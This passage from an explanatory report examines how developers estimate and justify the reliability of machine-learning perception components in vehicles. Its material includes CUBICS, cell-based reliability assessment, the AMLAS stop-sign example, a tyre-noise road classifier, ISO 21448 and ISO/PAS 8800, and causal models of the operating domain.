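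Some of that difference may come from the size of the objects in each scene. In daytime images from the validation set, 74 per cent of people on motorways were less than 32 pixels tall after resizing for the detector, compared with 63 per cent on city streets. Recall can therefore be low in a situation because people there are farther away, even if the conditions do not make them harder to recognise.

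### Changes after deployment

CUBICS gives old and new evidence equal weight. Suppose a detector fails in 1 per cent of its first 10,000 encounters, and a scratched lens then raises the rate to 5 per cent. After another 1,000 encounters, the estimate is only 1.4 per cent. The estimate's uncertainty keeps falling because the method assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation.

Herd and colleagues list discounting older evidence as future work. If each new encounter reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 0.1 per cent, the estimate would reach about 3.5 per cent after the same 1,000 encounters. But the evidence would then never count for more than about 1,000 recent encounters, so even a run with no failures would only show that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Developers who need to show a much lower rate have to keep the old evidence and detect changes another way, for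 example by comparing recent results with the long-term average.

The combined guarantee also covers only defined situations. It gives no weight to an unanticipated condition, such as wildfire smoke, or the car may classify that condition as the most similar defined situation. A cautious developer could add a situation for everything else and assume that the component always fails there, as Kläs and colleagues did for out-of-scope use.

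### What recall per object leaves out

The road-image study counts every labelled person equally, so a distant figure on the pavement has the same weight as someone directly ahead of the car. Its recall of 0.65 therefore does not show that a car would miss about a third of the people it might hit. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is more critical, and suggest weighting misses by severity. They also note that misses may cluster within a situation, such as among people in dark clothing at night.

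The pedestrian contract requires the detector to find a person in the next image after missing them twice in a row. The study also can't show whether the detector would do this, because each labelled image in BDD100K comes from a different video.

Each CUBICS update needs only a success or a failure, so the method does not require per-object recall. Developers could treat each encounter with a pedestrian as one trial and count it as a success only if the detector met the whole contract, including the limit on consecutive misses. Shadow mode suits this because it records continuous driving. There would be fewer trials than labelled people, so the estimates would be less precise, but they would apply to the guarantee the car depends on.

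### Dividing the inputs instead of the conditions

Even a narrowly defined situation contains very different images. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the space of possible inputs instead. They make each region, or cell, so small that every input in it should have the same correct label. The probability that the model gets a random input wrong is then:

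λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the model's error rate within cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that an input in actual use falls in that cell. This has the same form as the combined guarantee in CUBICS, but the two methods get their numbers in different ways:

| | CUBICS | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A combination of conditions, such as rain at night | A cell of very similar inputs |
| Error rate | Recorded outcomes in that situation | Tests on random inputs from the cell |
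| Frequency | Observed frequency of conditions | A smooth curve fitted to a dataset |
| Unit without data | Full uncertainty | The model's most common answer counts as correct |

In Dong and colleagues' main example, a model classifies points in a square. They divide the square into 250 × 250 cells, each 0.004 wide, because the closest points with different labels are about that far apart. They estimate an error rate of 0.49 per cent, although the model got 1.8 per cent of ordinary test points wrong.

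Dong and colleagues attribute the low error rates within cells to the model's robustness, but the treatment of empty cells may also contribute. If the model confidently gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method records no errors there. They acknowledge that relying on the model's answers in this way is a strong assumption where the model performs very badly, and suggest asking people to label more inputs. Since they also assume that their data represent actual use, the ordinary test provides more direct evidence of the error rate. A guarantee based on the lower figure could understate that rate almost fourfold.

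Dong and colleagues' upper limit on the error rate is also too precise. With 97.5 per cent confidence, they put it at 0.4899 per cent, barely above their estimate of 0.4891 per cent. Their formula gives this limit only if the figure they list as the variance is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the limit should be about 0.9 per cent. Either way, the calculation treats errors in different cells as independent. The curve that supplies the frequencies smooths the data over a distance of 0.2, or 50 cell widths, so an error in one part of the curve affects thousands of cells. They concede that independence is hard to justify in practice.

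Dividing the input space into cells is impossible for images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress images into a few numbers, estimate the frequencies from those numbers, and test on slightly altered copies of randomly selected existing images. They tried this on a small wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training the robot's detector on images altered to mislead it made it more robust, but reduced its average precision on ordinary images from 0.98 to about 0.81. They conclude that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall.

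For image data, this means adding variations on known cases to the test set. These can reveal that a detector recognises a pedestrian in one foggy photograph but fails once a little noise is added. But a thousand altered copies of that photograph would still show the same people in the same fog, so a guarantee for fog also needs photographs from other foggy days.

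## What surveys, case studies and standards show about practice

A guarantee for driving in fog assumes a definition of fog, and engineers can check that assumption only if it is written down. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examines which assumptions researchers state for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as cars or robots.

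### 423 assumptions from 104 papers

One review covered 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance, which means monitoring and correcting a system while it operates. The review extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from the papers.

Their method was grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. They first marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it and any stated consequence of an assumption failing. They looked for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as the word "assume". They then merged their labels into 14 types of assumption and nine types of guarantee, and finally sorted the assumption types into four categories. Two people coded a sample of 10 to 20 per cent to check consistency. One assumption could belong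 to several types, so the shares below are of 637 tags:

| Category | Share of tags | Example of such an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | A given equation describes the car's motion |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other drivers obey the speed limit |
| Physical | 18.7% | The car starts within a metre of the lane centre |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The detector never misses a person three times in a row |

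Safety was the most common type of guarantee, accounting for 27 per cent of guarantee tags. Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees about performance or feasibility (that a workable plan exists), even though perception errors can easily make a system unsafe. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers often leave the connection between reliable perception and safety implicit.

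These counts show how often each type of assumption appears, which is weaker evidence than a count of papers that left out an assumption they needed. A proof about a robot that measures its position with a simple sensor needs no assumption about learned perception, and Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 104 papers needed one. They acknowledge that the largest tag, for properties of the mathematical model, may include some assumptions about sensing. They add that their search favoured modelling and verification over deployment studies, and that page limits may explain some omissions. The survey therefore describes how researchers report guarantees, and manufacturers may document theirs differently.

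Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state the perception quality their guarantees need, such as a minimum recall, and test what happens when it falls. They cite a controller by Yang and Ozay whose safety proof allows at most k missing measurements in any m consecutive ones. The pedestrian contract has the same form, with k = 2 and m = 3. For guarantees that involve chance, they recommend separating two sources of it:

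Pr_D[Pr_Ω(guarantee holds) ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ

Here Ω stands for chance during operation and D for chance in collecting the data. The 30,000 failure-free trials calculated earlier correspond to α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05. If a developer reports only α or only δ, readers cannot tell both how rare failures are claimed to be and how well the test data support that claim.

### Recognising a wet road from tyre noise

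A safety argument written with a manufacturer is better evidence about practice. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) describes one for a Porsche component that uses microphones in the wheel housings to classify the road as dry or not dry. The car then adapts its chassis control, for example by adjusting the suspension or spoiler.

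In an earlier version, the car limited how much the component could affect its behaviour, so the hazard analysis assigned the component no safety integrity level under ISO 26262. The engineers wanted to relax those limits to get more benefit from it. This introduced a requirement that the component must not report "dry" when the road is not dry, rated ASIL B, the second lowest of the standard's four integrity levels.

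Mistaking a dry road for a wet one is harmless, because it only makes the car more cautious. The component can therefore report "not dry" whenever the evidence is uncertain. It combines readings from several microphones over several time steps before it reports "dry", and reports "not dry" if they conflict. A pedestrian detector has no output that is always safe, because false alarms can cause collisions too.

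When only one kind of error is dangerous, it is also clearer what to measure. Suppose a test contains 9,000 recordings of dry roads and 1,000 of wet ones. A component that always reports "dry" is right 90 per cent of the time but breaks its guarantee on every wet road. If it always reported "not dry", it would never break the guarantee, but it would be useless and right only 10 per cent of the time. Burton and colleagues examined precision and recall for each class and used them to choose the component's decision threshold.

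The learning method was unusually easy to inspect. Training turns the sound into a set of features and produces a prototype, or typical example, for each class. During driving, the component works in three steps:

1. It extracts the same features from the current sound.
2. It adjusts the "dry" prototype to the current driving context, using a polynomial fitted during training.
3. It reports "dry" only if the sound is within a set distance of the adjusted prototype.

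Engineers could compare the prototypes with what they knew about the sound of dry and wet roads. They could also show that small changes in the input cannot cause large changes in the distance. This let them vary fewer factors, such as tread depth, in the road tests. Both arguments would have been harder to make for a large neural network.

The operating domain was also comparatively simple, but still too large to test exhaustively. Burton and colleagues identified three main influences on the sound: the tyres, the road surface and the medium the sound travels through. Dividing these into properties such as tyre pressure and rubber mixture gave an unmanageable number of combinations, so experts judged which properties could affect each other. For tyre dimensions, for instance, they tested only the smallest and largest sizes. When the listed properties could not explain a road test result,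 the engineers revised the list.

The analysis also found that a single "dry" prototype did not generalise well to completely new road surfaces. Adjusting the prototype to the context sometimes moved it towards the sounds of wet roads, which made the dangerous error of mistaking a wet road for a dry one more likely. Burton and colleagues proposed adding a check for unfamiliar sounds during driving. Combining several time steps would not be enough, because an unusual road surface may sound dry at every step.

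Burton and colleagues considered the resulting safety case convincing. It covers the domain, the requirements, the choice of learning method, the training data and the trained component's performance. But they did not settle how good that performance must be, how detailed the list of properties should be or when testing can stop. Their acceptance criteria included a minimum accuracy for each class on every validation dataset, but they published no figures. The last step, from measured accuracy to the ASIL B requirement, therefore depends on engineering judgement. They recommended an outside review and did not report whether the version with the stricter requirement went into production.

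### The AMLAS stop-sign detector

A similar argument is much harder to complete for a detector that uses a deep neural network. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply the AMLAS guidance to an invented example, a stop-sign detector for a car on UK roads. It has three safety requirements:

- **Missed signs:** detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of it.
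- **False alarms:** report a stop sign that does not exist in fewer than 1 per cent of images.
- **Position:** place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The false-alarm limit makes sense only when considered with the rest of the car. At 30 images a second, a rate of 1 per cent would produce 18 false detections a minute, so the car must not brake in response to a detection in only one image.

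Paterson and colleagues translate all three requirements into a single requirement that the trained model achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Developers calculate average precision by lowering the detector's score threshold step by step and averaging its precision over the whole range of recall. A detection counts as correct only if its box sufficiently overlaps the true one.

A model can meet this target and fail the requirements. A detector that finds 91 per cent of the signs with no false alarms has an average precision of 0.91, but it misses more signs than the first requirement allows. Average precision can also stay high despite many false alarms. A detector that finds 96 per cent of the signs and scores them all above any false alarm has an average precision of at least 0.96, however many lower-scoring false alarms it produces. A car that uses a low threshold would receive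 all of them. Paterson and colleagues state that developers have to show that the chosen value satisfies the three requirements, but the example does not include that calculation. Separate limits on recall and false alarms at the threshold the car uses would be easier to justify.

The model must also reach 0.90 under varying rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels listed for these six features give 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every combination that can occur. In the example, the developers have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They also increase simulated fog until the score falls below 0.90, then compare that amount of fog with what they expect on the road. The car's computer needs a compressed version of the network with less precise weights, so the developers have to repeat the tests on that computer.

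### Published demonstrations and deployed systems

Paterson and colleagues also list systems to which researchers have applied AMLAS:

| System | What the work involved | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment advice for sepsis | Clinicians, developers and safety engineers defined unsafe treatments and derived requirements from them | Published study |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | An independent team wrote a safety case and evaluated the system in simulation | Published demonstration |
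| Wildfire alerts, an aerospace application | Researchers applied all six stages of AMLAS to missed fires and false alarms | Published demonstration |
| Support for prostate cancer diagnosis | Problems during deployment led to a new hazard analysis | Clinical trials and clinical use |

Only the prostate cancer system has a report of actual use. One hazard discovered during that use was that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Such a case would count as a success in an ordinary recall figure. The original hazard analysis had missed this hazard, so testing against the original requirements might not have found it.

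This is evidence that a safety case can change in response to experience, but Paterson and colleagues do not report rates of error or harm for any of the four systems. They also say that AMLAS has supported guidance for defence, England's National Health Service and the car industry. That shows that institutions find the method useful, but not that it makes systems safer. The lane-centring requirements and CUBICS are also demonstrations, and neither includes results from cars in service.

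### What the car standards leave to developers

ISO 21448 applies to vehicle functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the vehicle's surroundings, from driver assistance to full automation. It offers a general framework for the safety argument and guidance on design, testing and operation. It is not intended for established functions such as airbags and stability control, for which the industry already has trusted methods.

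The standard lets developers choose their own acceptance criteria and validation targets, so it does not specify the recall a particular pedestrian detector needs. Burton and colleagues noted in the tyre-noise study that the standard's 2019 predecessor required developers to set quantitative targets for each function themselves. They asked for industry standards on how to set these targets and choose training data.

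*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses AI components more directly. It covers hazards from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, combining concerns that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 treat separately. ISO's summary of the final draft lists the main topics as deriving safety requirements, data quality and completeness, protective measures in the system's architecture, testing, and the evidence a safety argument needs.

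The specification describes properties that developers can use to support a safety claim. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. The makers of a pedestrian detector therefore still have to decide which errors endanger people, which metrics measure those errors and what values are good enough. They must also justify those decisions in their safety case. This flexibility is sensible because the right values depend on the car, but two manufacturers could follow the same document and choose very different thresholds.

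ISO is revising both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. It began drafting the second edition of ISO 21448 in July 2026, and the 2022 edition remains current. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before agreeing a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and in October registered two parts of a full standard to follow it. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms, and *Part 2* will set general requirements that do not depend on the technology or application. Later parts will cover requirements specific to machine learning. In June 2026, ISO also started a technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive examples, which may be more immediately useful to developers who want to see how others set their targets.

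Aviation has detailed performance standards for particular functions, but Pai observed in 2025 that they do not address machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, a January 2026 paper, cites this guidance as a concept paper, which is less settled than a standard.

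### Causal models of the operating domain

Better standards alone would not supply the missing thresholds. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) judge that developers can't trace high-level risk criteria directly to performance metrics. Part of the difficulty is with assessing the whole car. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), researchers are still looking for effective safety metrics for automated driving systems and struggle to turn such metrics into pass-or-fail test criteria.

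Burton and colleagues propose a causal model of the operating domain as the remedy. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) develop a method for building one. A structural causal model describes how each variable depends on its direct causes and on chance. Their version adds explicit constraints and covers the environment, the context and the system's internal state, so that engineers can trace how a condition leads to a hazard and derive requirements from it.

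An invented example shows what this could add. Rain makes a pedestrian detector less reliable and also makes the road slippery:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with pedestrians | 90% | 10% |
| Detector finds the person too late | 1% | 5% |
| Late detection leads to a collision | 10% | 40% |
| Collisions per 10,000 encounters | 9 | 20 |

The total is 29 collisions. Multiplying the average rate of late detection, 1.4 per cent, by the average chance of a collision, 13 per cent, would underestimate this at 18, because the two are not independent.

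Suppose the limit is 20 collisions per 10,000 encounters. If performance in dry weather stays the same, rain can account for at most 11 of them, so the detector can be late in no more than 2.75 per cent of encounters in rain. This turns the risk criterion into a measurable requirement for a particular condition. Alternatively, tyres that halved the chance of a collision on wet roads would bring the total down to 19 without any change to the detector.

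Engineers need to know the causes to choose the right remedy. If raindrops on the lens cause most of the late detections, a lens wiper might reduce them from 5 to 2 per cent and the total to 17. If the real cause is that umbrellas hide people's heads and shoulders, the wiper won't help. Tests that show only that late detections increase in rain are consistent with both explanations, so the engineers would have to clean the lens and test again, or compare results for people with and without umbrellas.

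Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with examples from automated driving, in which they analyse hazards and derive safety requirements. Engineers who use the method still have to justify the model. In a 2026 article about this research, the University of York asks how to know whether such a model adequately represents the causes, uncertainties and limits on which a safety claim depends. If the engineers in the example left umbrellas out of their model, they might fit the wiper expecting 17 collisions and still have 29.
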